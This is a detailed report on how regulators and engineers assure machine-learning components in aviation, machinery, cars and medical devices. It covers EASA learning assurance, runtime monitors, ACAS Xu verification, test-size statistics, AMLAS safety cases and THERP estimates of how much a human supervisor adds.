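The maker first defines the model's operational design domain, which may be narrower than the aircraft's but also need extra parameters, such as the age of the weather report. The allowed range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, a wet runway has to be longer than a dry one. Experts on the aircraft and on the model then review the parameters.

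The maker next specifies how accurate and representative the data must be, records where they came from, and divides them into three sets: one to train the model, one to compare candidate versions, and an independent one for the final test.

Before training, the maker also writes down the type of model, the measure of error and the performance it expects. The maker then repeats training until the model reaches that performance on the second set, and opens the test set only after that. The maker checks how the model performs with small disturbances, such as noise in a wind reading, and with rare, out-of-domain and deliberately misleading inputs. If the model fails and the maker changes it in response, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the maker may have to collect a new one.

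The finished model then has to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually far less powerful than the machines used to train it. Engineers convert the model to another format and may store its weights with fewer digits. Either change could alter the model's outputs, so they must show that the installed version keeps the properties of the tested one, and run the test set again on the installed version.

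Finally, the maker checks that its testing was adequate. EASA expects the evaluation to cover every pair of parameters in the domain. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 1,125 combinations of two ranges, which is feasible to test. Combining all ten parameters gives nearly 9.8 million, so testing only pairs could easily miss a fault that appears only with a wet runway, a tailwind and a heavy aircraft.

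The least settled requirement concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between the error seen in development and the error to expect in service. EASA asks for a guaranteed limit on it and quotes a classical result from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and d (the VC dimension) measures how many different patterns this kind of model can fit. For a modest network with d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 1 percent, the formula gives a gap of 0.55. For a model that was wrong 1 percent of the time in training, the theorem therefore guarantees only that it will be wrong at most 56 percent of the time in service. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 12 billion examples.

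EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. Until theory improves, it would accept limits derived from a large separate test set, though very rare errors are hard to measure by testing. It also warns that these figures are averages. A diversion model that errs once in 1,000 cases overall might err once in 20 when a storm closes several airports at once and the pilot most needs it.

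### What EASA asks about the person

The concept paper separates two kinds of explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of the model's inner workings to find faults. Pilots and controllers need information they can use when making a decision. For a proposed landing airport, that might be the runway length, the length the aircraft needs and the fuel it will have left on landing. A pilot can check those figures against other instruments, but not a confidence score of 94 percent.

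The maker must also list the intended users, state what training and skill it assumes they have, and involve their representatives from planning through approval. It must describe how people will work with the system both when it performs well and when it performs badly. Another objective addresses the loss of skill. A pilot who accepts proposed airports for years may become slow at finding one unaided. The maker must assess that risk and provide training that preserves the skill and ends with an evaluation.

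In a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer who repeats an inspection without seeing the tool's result would meet that standard, but one who reads the result and agrees with it probably would not.

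If the model is too opaque to meet every objective, EASA expects the maker to deal with the remaining risk by other means. A maker could meet the human-factors objectives without showing how many of the model's errors the person catches, and the same is true of Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Where the rules stand in October 2026

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA applies through conditions agreed for individual projects. Binding rules are coming because aviation and motor vehicle laws must incorporate the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act leaves these sectors mainly to their own laws, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

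EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, setting out a general framework for trustworthy AI across aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to build that framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that the agency was still working towards the requirements for each branch in September. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

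The technical detail will come largely from a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish it in June 2026, according to the committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). That date has passed, and *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the European standards body EUROCAE, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

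The 2025 draft covers only locked models trained on labelled examples, up to level C. It leaves out human factors, for which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. A maker could therefore satisfy the whole standard for its diversion model without showing that pilots notice bad proposals, even though the model may have qualified for level C on the assumption that they do.

### The American approach: one project at a time

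Europe is writing general rules first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from particular applications, and settles new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap limits the first approvals to locked models.

In an early case, Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. It deliberately chose a level D function, where a poor recommendation has minor consequences and the pilot decides. Collins described the network, its domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed how that evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA made no concession for the network being only one part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the project as proof that learned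 components can be certified under existing processes. It is good evidence for minor functions, but little evidence for level C and none for levels A and B.

The two authorities also disagree about what deserves most attention. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process, and wants requirements for the finished model: its precision, expected error, and behaviour inside and outside its domain, how confident the maker can be in its outputs, how strongly those outputs react to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA's emphasis seems right for a neural network, since a careful process can still produce a poor model. But a sound approval also needs records of the process, because test results are only as trustworthy as the test data, and only those records can show that the developers kept the test data separate from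 the training data.

### A simple guard around a complex component

Runtime assurance allows the use of a component that nobody can fully verify. The designer adds two conventional parts, a monitor and a simple, predictable backup, and certifies both to the level required for the hazard. The monitor checks the component's output, or the state of the aircraft, against a safety limit and switches control to the backup if the limit is about to be crossed.

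An aircraft that taxis by itself might have a network that estimates its position from camera images and a monitor that can trigger the brakes. Suppose the pavement ends 10 metres from the centre line. In the worst case, the aircraft drifts sideways at half a metre per second, the monitor takes two seconds to react, and the brakes take four seconds to stop the aircraft. The aircraft could drift three metres in that time, so the monitor must trigger the brakes before the aircraft is seven metres from the line. If the monitor and brakes work, the aircraft stays on the pavement whatever the network outputs.

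The argument depends on the monitor measuring position correctly. If it uses the same camera as the network, their errors would be dependent, since glare could affect both. A satellite receiver would be a better source. The backup must also be safe from every state in which it may take over. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so a designer may struggle to find a backup that is both simple and safe. A cautious monitor also raises frequent false alarms, which block taxiways and tempt operators to loosen the limit.

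The diversion model would suit this approach. A few lines of ordinary code could reject any proposed airport that has too short a runway or is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. Provided that the airport and fuel data were correct, this would remove the two most dangerous errors without relying on the pilot to notice them. The pilot would still have to judge things that are hard to capture in rules, such as whether a storm will reach the airport before the aircraft does.

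In its guidance, EASA likewise expects the system to detect inputs outside the model's domain and to keep the operation safe when they occur. EASA notes that detection is fairly simple for a short table of numbers but much harder for images, since no one can list the limits of what may appear in them.

### ACAS Xu: what a proof proves

Collision avoidance is one of the most attractive uses for learned software, but *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, finds that it is still unclear how to certify it. The best-known experiment in proving how a neural network behaves involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

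ACAS Xu was designed around a large table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds, previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height, the table scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes.

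Each network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the set of neurons passing on their input is fixed, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. But 300 neurons with two possible states each have about 10^90 combinations, far too many to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that searches these combinations efficiently. The user states a property, and the program looks for any input that violates it. One property required that the network never advise "no turn needed" when an intruder was 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex found no violation in the networks to which the property applied. This result covers every combination of input values in that region, whereas tests can check only a finite number.

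In another search, Reluplex found a fault. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have either repeated that advice or cancelled it. Reluplex produced an input for which the network did neither. This result is useful too, because it gives the developers an exact case to examine.

The proofs are narrow. They cover the ten properties that the researchers chose, most of them for only part of the input range, and EASA still describes such methods as limited to local evaluations. They concern a single piece of advice, but a collision develops over many seconds, and each turn changes the next input. Later researchers have analysed whole encounters, but only by making assumptions about how both aircraft move. A proof also assumes the inputs are correct, so it doesn't protect against a sensor that reports the intruder in the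 wrong place. Finally, it applies to the network as the verification program represents it, and the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently.

Unlike most learned components, ACAS Xu and the Collins network each imitate a calculation that engineers could already perform. The correct answer is available for any input, so the maker can generate as much test data as it likes and state useful properties in numbers. Nobody has a formula for whether an image shows a person, so similar proofs for a camera model usually establish only that small changes to an image don't change the answer.

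### Machinery: how close the model is to the safety function

Factory standards resemble aviation's. IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level divides that limit by ten. As in aviation, these limits apply to random hardware faults, while software is subject to rules on how it is developed.

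A camera model may be far less reliable than a machine requires. Suppose a model must stop a press whenever a hand enters it, a hand enters once an hour, and the model misses one hand in 1,000. That is one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit of one per million hours. Taking many images of each hand gives the model more chances to detect it, but a dark glove that hides the hand in one image will probably hide it in the next.

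ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, helps designers decide how to treat such a model. Designers first classify the AI by how it is used. At usage level A, the model is part of the safety system during operation. This level is split into A1 and A2 according to whether the model can make the safety function's decisions automatically. At level B, which is split the same way, engineers use AI only to develop the safety system. At level C, the model is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the designer has separated the model from the safety function so well that the model has no effect on safety.

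The report then places the technology in one of three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but designers can identify additional methods that cover what the standards miss. Nobody knows of adequate methods for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might be in Class I, and a large image network in Class II at best.

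Together, the two scales encourage designers to give the model a less critical role rather than perfect it. If a conventional light curtain stops the press and the camera model only slows it when someone approaches, the model drops from A1 to C. The light curtain then protects the worker's hand, and a missed detection by the model mostly causes wear and lost production. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements, and it was still in draft in 2025.

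European law will become stricter on 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply. A maker of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must have an independent body assess them, even if it has followed every harmonised standard. The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and the maker must enable it to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. "Self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the term also covers a locked model, which learned only beforehand, and most models that a cautious maker would install are locked.

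### Cars: approval on condition that the driver is watched

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible (SAE Level 2). A national authority approves each type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. The United States does not take part, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

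The maker submits a description of the system and its limits, along with a safety analysis. The authority's experts examine these documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. After sale, the maker must monitor the system and report safety problems. The regulation has no equivalent of EASA's learning assurance, so a maker need not show how it selected its training data. The authority mainly assesses how the car behaves, and relies on the driver to handle situations the tests did not cover.

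The car must check that the driver is paying attention, by detecting hands on the wheel and the direction of the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away for about five seconds (about 180 metres at 130 kilometres per hour), the system must give a warning and then strengthen it. If the driver still does not respond, the system must bring the car to a controlled stop. The maker may not advertise the system in a way that leads customers to overestimate it.

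The first version of the regulation required the driver to start or confirm manoeuvres such as a lane change. An amendment that took effect in 2025 lets the system start them itself on motorways. This makes the driver's task harder, because drivers who decide to change lanes have usually checked the next lane already, but when the car starts the manoeuvre they must check after it has begun.

No other regime described here makes continuous checks on the supervisor a condition of approval. EASA asks whether the pilot's role is realistic, but the diversion model doesn't monitor the pilot's gaze. However, a camera can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they have understood that the car is about to make a mistake. The software that tracks their gaze is also often a trained model, which can make errors in poor light or when drivers wear sunglasses, so the car may depend on one learned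 component to check that the driver is supervising another.

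## What evidence shows that an AI component is good enough?

Makers of scanners, aircraft and tablet-inspection cameras file different documents, but much of what they file is meant to show how often the component will fail in use. Tests can show this fairly well when the limit is one failure in a thousand, but no practical test is long enough to show one in a billion, so the maker also needs other kinds of evidence. For many approved medical devices, the public record does not include even the easier kind of test.

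### Validation, step by step

The maker first defines the intended use and the acceptance criteria, because someone who has already seen the results could choose criteria to fit them. The criteria should reflect how much harm each error could cause, whereas a single accuracy figure counts all errors equally. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph.

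The maker then assembles the data. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, calls for three separate sets, as EASA does. The developers' colleagues collect the third set, the verification data, to try to make the model fail. Developers never see this set, so they can't tune the model to pass the test. The access rules in the draft Annex 22 serve the same purpose.

Labels need as much care as images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model's error rate fell by 30 percent when three specialists decided the correct labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Some of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

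Test data can lose their independence by accident, which engineers call data leakage. Suppose a factory photographs each of 2,000 tablets five times and then splits the 10,000 images at random into training and test sets. Nearly every tablet in the test set will also appear in the training set, so the model can score well by recognising individual tablets. The same problem arises when one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set. Engineers can prevent this by splitting the data by tablet, or preferably by production batch, and by patient for medical scans, before doing anything else with the data.

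Even when training and test data are properly separated, they reflect the same local practices if they come from one hospital. If its staff use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, a model can learn to recognise that machine's images and classify them as abnormal. The model will still score well on test data from the same hospital. Data from a separate site are a harder test because this shortcut will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. The second hospital may also have different scanners, patients and ways of recording a diagnosis.

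Once the data is ready, the maker locks the model, runs it on the verification data, breaks the results down by subgroup and tests unusual inputs. Hawkins and colleagues note that 93.6 percent of the training data for DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure came from men. A high average score on such data is weak evidence that the model works for women. Unusual inputs are hard to cover because conditions can combine in so many ways. If a model reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and the test set will lack many of them. The National Academies committee also recommends changing the background of test images but not the object, because if the model's answer changes, it was relying on the background.

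Finally, the maker tests the whole process with the people who will use it, because a model can pass its own tests and still be a poor tool. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, a model that identifies vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The model's precision and recall met the requirements, but its performance dropped when the images were noisy. Usability scores were also low because people had trouble interpreting its decisions in complex, fast-changing scenes. This was a small preliminary study of an experimental system.

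### How many tablets the test needs

Suppose a factory wants to show that its camera misses at most one defective tablet in 1,000, a sensitivity of at least 99.9 percent. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the model finds every one of n independent defective tablets is (1 − p)^n. After a perfect result, the factory asks how high p could still be. By convention it rules out any p that would have given a perfect result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies:

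(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is:

p ≈ 3/n

The factory needs about 3,000 defective tablets to bring the bound down to 0.001, and the model must find them all. If the model misses one, the factory needs about 4,750, and if it misses two, about 6,300. If one tablet in 1,000 is defective, the factory would need three million tablets from ordinary production to get 3,000 defective ones, and someone would have to find them without relying on the camera. The factory could break tablets on purpose instead, but a tablet cracked with a hammer may not look like one cracked in the press.

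A model that meets the requirement can also fail this test. If its true miss rate is one tablet in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of finding all 3,000. To have a good chance of passing, the maker needs either a much better model or a much larger test.

Small subgroups provide very little evidence. If a test set contains 20 tablets with hairline cracks and the model finds all 20, it could still miss 14 percent of such tablets. The same arithmetic applies to hospitals. A model that performs well at ten hospitals chosen at random could still fail at about a quarter of all hospitals, however many patients each of the ten contributed.

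The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten photographs each of 300 tablets are closer to 300 trials than to 3,000.

Above all, the tests must resemble actual use. Suppose a model finds every chipped tablet but misses 2 percent of cracked ones, and its maker tests it at a factory where cracks make up 1 percent of defects. About 30 of the 3,000 defective tablets are then cracked, and the model has a 55 percent chance of finding them all. If it does, the maker claims a sensitivity of at least 99.9 percent, which is true at that factory. At a second factory, where a brittle coating makes half of all defects cracks, the same model misses 1 percent of defective tablets, ten times what the claim allows.

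*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a software reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that engineers have no method for converting it into a figure for another environment. The problem is at least as serious for learned components. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a review of 329 publications on AI safety in which incomplete and biased training data repeatedly came up as an unsolved problem.

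### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

By the rule above, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

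Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults does not greatly reduce the testing time needed to show that a component is reliable enough. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Similarly, retraining a neural network can change its answers on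 inputs it used to handle correctly.

Components that act rarely are a partial exception. The model that proposes airports for diversions runs about once every 1,000 flight hours, so a limit of one failure per billion hours would allow one bad proposal in a million diversions. Three million simulated diversions would be enough, and they would take three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this possibility for slow systems, but add that checking whether each answer is correct can take much longer than producing it.

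Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that this moves the doubt to the test equipment. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of storm, or the program that marks the answers is built on the same mistaken assumption as the model, three million perfect results will not reveal the fault. They think their original message otherwise still holds, but deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can afford.

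### What else can support the claim

Some of the evidence can come from the component's design and how the maker built it. A simple design that changes little from a proven one deserves more trust than a novel one. A maker's good record also helps, but only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. Mathematical proofs can rule out particular faults, but they have the same limits as the proofs about ACAS Xu.

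Butler and Finelli explain why nobody can rely on reliability figures that assume redundant programs fail independently. If three separately developed programs vote on every decision and each is wrong once in a million runs, then under that assumption two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Three neural networks trained on the same images would probably make dependent errors too, because they share the gaps in the data.

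Redundancy still helps, but the maker has to measure how much, and rare joint failures are as hard to observe as other rare events. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

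The most dependable solution is to give the component a smaller role. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A feasible test, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, would support that figure. At that rate, software that a plant needs once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years, and separate safety equipment can reduce the risk further. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to aircraft by having a simple certified monitor enforce the critical limit.

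Engineers disagree about what to conclude when a component must keep the critical role. Some regard failure probabilities for design faults as meaningless and would rather insist on better engineering practice. Others would accept certification without any reliability figure because long enough tests are impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, arguing that choosing between two sets of practices requires asking which makes accidents rarer. They seem right, since a regulator who approves a system without a figure still accepts some risk without stating how large it is.

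### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

No single test is enough, so a maker has to combine several kinds of evidence. An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a written argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. For the tablet camera, the claim might be that it misses at most one defective tablet in 1,000. The evidence is the perfect result on 3,000 tablets. The argument explains why that result supports the claim, including why those tablets resemble the ones the factory will make. The argument is often the weakest part, and a folder of test reports usually leaves it out.

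AMLAS is a six-stage method for building such a case while developers build the component. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate much of the method with a pedestrian-detection system.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | States what the whole system needs from the component | From 50 metres, the car must identify people on or close to a crossing in their correct position |
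| 2. Requirements | Turns that need into something measurable | The box drawn around a person is at most 10 percent too large in any dimension |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Images in sunlight, under cloud, under street lamps and by headlight on rural roads |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the main decisions | If errors cluster in bright sunlight, the team collects more such images |
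| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers have not seen | Fog, rain and ice, with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests it within the system | The car's computer must process each image in time |

Each stage ends with a section of the written argument, which must state its assumptions and any known weaknesses. For example, a team may use a public collection of pedestrian images that shows only a few types of crossing, but must explain why this is acceptable where the car will drive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the complete process, which produces 34 pieces of evidence, to an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

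AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements set by the wider system are correct, and leaves the proof to a separate safety case for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues want those requirements to account for human oversight and automation bias. But if the wider analysis assumes that a driver catches more errors than drivers really do, the component's safety case can be flawless while the system is unsafe. A similar problem arises with the pilot in aviation's draft standard.

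A more basic objection, raised by Nancy Leveson and other critics, is that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that they had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

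Defenders answer that the case should include a structured challenge, in which reviewers write specific doubts into the document, such as "all 3,000 tablets came from one press". The case remains incomplete until the maker has answered each doubt with evidence or openly accepted the remaining risk. A specific doubt is harder to dismiss than a vague suspicion because it makes clear what evidence is needed, in this example tablets from another press.

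The challengers also need to be independent. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited third party check that each case is complete and its evidence authentic. The National Academies committee suggests that several teams write the requirements separately, because disagreements between them would expose assumptions that a single team might miss.

This is a good answer in principle, and AMLAS already includes part of it, since a separate group tries to break the model. But a challenge achieves little if the maker chooses the challengers and can overrule them. It is also unclear how many faults such reviews find. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the software industry has collected little evidence on whether its recommended safety practices work, and the same is true of assurance cases.

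### The evidence behind approved medical devices

Several surveys have examined what makers of approved devices have published. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices on the FDA's list. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56 percent) and reported that there was none for 218. For the other 180, the documents did not indicate whether there had been a study. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective and only 12 were randomised; the design of the other 259 was not specified. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

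An overlapping survey, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found six randomised trials. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. If half of those 300 cases had the disease, a product that found all 150 could still have a miss rate of up to 2 percent. That may be acceptable for many uses, but a sample of 300 contains few cases from each subgroup. If 15 of the 150 belonged to a particular ethnic group, a product that found all 15 could still have a miss rate of about 18 percent in that group.

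The published literature fills only part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products, and only 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's results for it. Reporting is also incomplete outside America. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan had complete information on the sex, age and ethnicity of the patients in its standalone tests, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

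Evidence that patients fare better is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found such tests for only three of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Its search used automated queries for published studies and looked for trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries, so it could have missed some trials. Even if ten times as many devices had been tested, they would make up only about 2 percent of the total.

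These surveys cover only public evidence, and the FDA may have seen more in confidential applications. Not every product needs an outcome trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, can reasonably be judged on whether its measurements are right. The public evidence is also thin largely because the law's 510(k) route mainly requires a product to perform as well as one already on sale.

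A hospital, though, needs the missing details to judge whether the results apply to its own patients. It can partly make up for their absence by running the software on its past scans before relying on it. If the software finds all of 300 confirmed cases, the hospital can be fairly confident that the software misses no more than one in 100 such cases among similar patients. To learn how many of the remaining errors its radiologists would catch, the hospital would have to test the radiologists working with the software.

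## How much safety does a human supervisor add?

A supervisor adds safety only where the model is wrong, so the useful figure is how often the supervisor misses the model's errors. Few of the approval rules described so far require anyone to measure this. A supervisor's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### Two chances to catch a defect

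Suppose a tablet camera misses 2 percent of defective tablets. An operator then looks at every tablet the camera has accepted, and in tests this operator misses 20 percent of defects. A defective tablet reaches a patient only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(operator misses, given that the camera has missed)

If the operator finds defects the camera misses as easily as any others, the combined miss rate is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent. In a batch of one million tablets with 1,000 defective ones, the camera misses 20 and the operator catches 16 of them, which cuts the risk by a factor of five.

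That calculation assumes that the camera and the operator make errors independently. At the other extreme, the 20 cracks the camera misses are all hairline cracks that nobody can see in the image, so the operator misses them too and the combined miss rate stays at 2 percent.

The operator's average score cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. In a test on 1,000 defective tablets, the operator misses 200. Those 200 could include all 20 tablets that the camera missed, or only four of them, and the operator's miss rate would be 20 percent either way.

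To find out, the factory has to test the operator on defective tablets that the camera missed. With only 20 such tablets, the estimate is imprecise. If the operator finds 16 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the operator's miss rate runs from about 6 to 44 percent, which puts the combined miss rate between 0.1 and 0.9 percent. Collecting 100 of the camera's misses would narrow the range, but would take about 5,000 defective tablets.

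### Estimating dependence with THERP

Nuclear safety analysts faced this problem decades ago, because power plants often rely on one human action to back up another. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) illustrates the problem with a technician who calibrates three safety instruments. If the technician miscalibrates each one once in 100 times, and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a million times.

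But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three, and sets it up wrongly once in 100 jobs. Each instrument then seems to need adjusting, and Swain and Guttmann assume that the adjustment is small half the time and large the other half. One technician in ten miscalibrates all three instruments without becoming suspicious when the adjustment is small, but only one in 1,000 does when it is large. On these assumptions, all three instruments are wrong about once in 2,000 jobs, roughly 500 times as often as independence predicts.

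Analysts often cannot trace the shared cause in this much detail, so THERP also offers five standard levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five. Applied to the tablet line, it is:

P(operator misses, given that the camera has missed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the operator's miss rate if the errors are independent, and a is the degree of dependence. In effect, the operator always misses a fraction a of the tablets that the camera missed, and misses the rest at the usual rate k. For low dependence a is 1/20, so if k is 0.20, the operator misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24 percent, of these tablets.

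| Dependence | a | Operator's miss rate on the camera's misses | Combined miss rate | Defective tablets released per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 0.48% | about 5 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 0.63% | about 6 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 1.2% | 12 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% | 20 |

Dependence also limits how much improving the operator's performance helps. Suppose training cuts the operator's own miss rate from 20 percent to 1 percent. With independent errors, the combined miss rate falls twentyfold, from 0.4 to 0.02 percent. With high dependence, it falls only from 1.2 to 1.01 percent. A factory with high dependence would gain more by giving the operator different information, such as the tablet's weight or a view from another angle.

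The values of a are judgements. Swain and Guttmann considered a logarithmic scale but rejected it because it gave joint error rates that seemed unrealistically low to them. They had also used evenly spaced levels, but dropped them because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. They called the values they chose interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

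Yang and Park have begun to test them with student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of steps in starting up a reactor, they estimated degrees of dependence between 20 and 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and every pair they list had at least one joint failure, so the estimates are probably too high.

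THERP is also difficult to use here because it describes successive human actions. A model and a person might be less dependent than two people because they process an image differently, or more dependent if the person can see the model's verdict while deciding. The table is therefore best used as a range. A maker whose safety argument works only with zero dependence needs either direct evidence of independence or a better safeguard.

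### When the person sees only the flagged items

So far the operator has checked every tablet the camera accepted. An operator who reviews only the flagged tablets never sees the defects the camera misses, so the combined miss rate cannot fall below the camera's own 2 percent.

The combined miss rate can rise well above the camera's own 2 percent, because the operator may return real defects to the batch. If the operator misses 20 percent of the defects the camera flags, the combined rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20, or 21.6 percent. Of 1,000 defective tablets, 216 would reach patients, compared with 20 if the factory threw away everything the camera flagged.

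The factory may still want the review, because most flags are false. Suppose the camera accepts 95 percent of sound tablets. It then flags 49,950 of the 999,000 sound tablets, along with 980 of the 1,000 defective ones, so the operator reviews about 51 false flags for every real defect.

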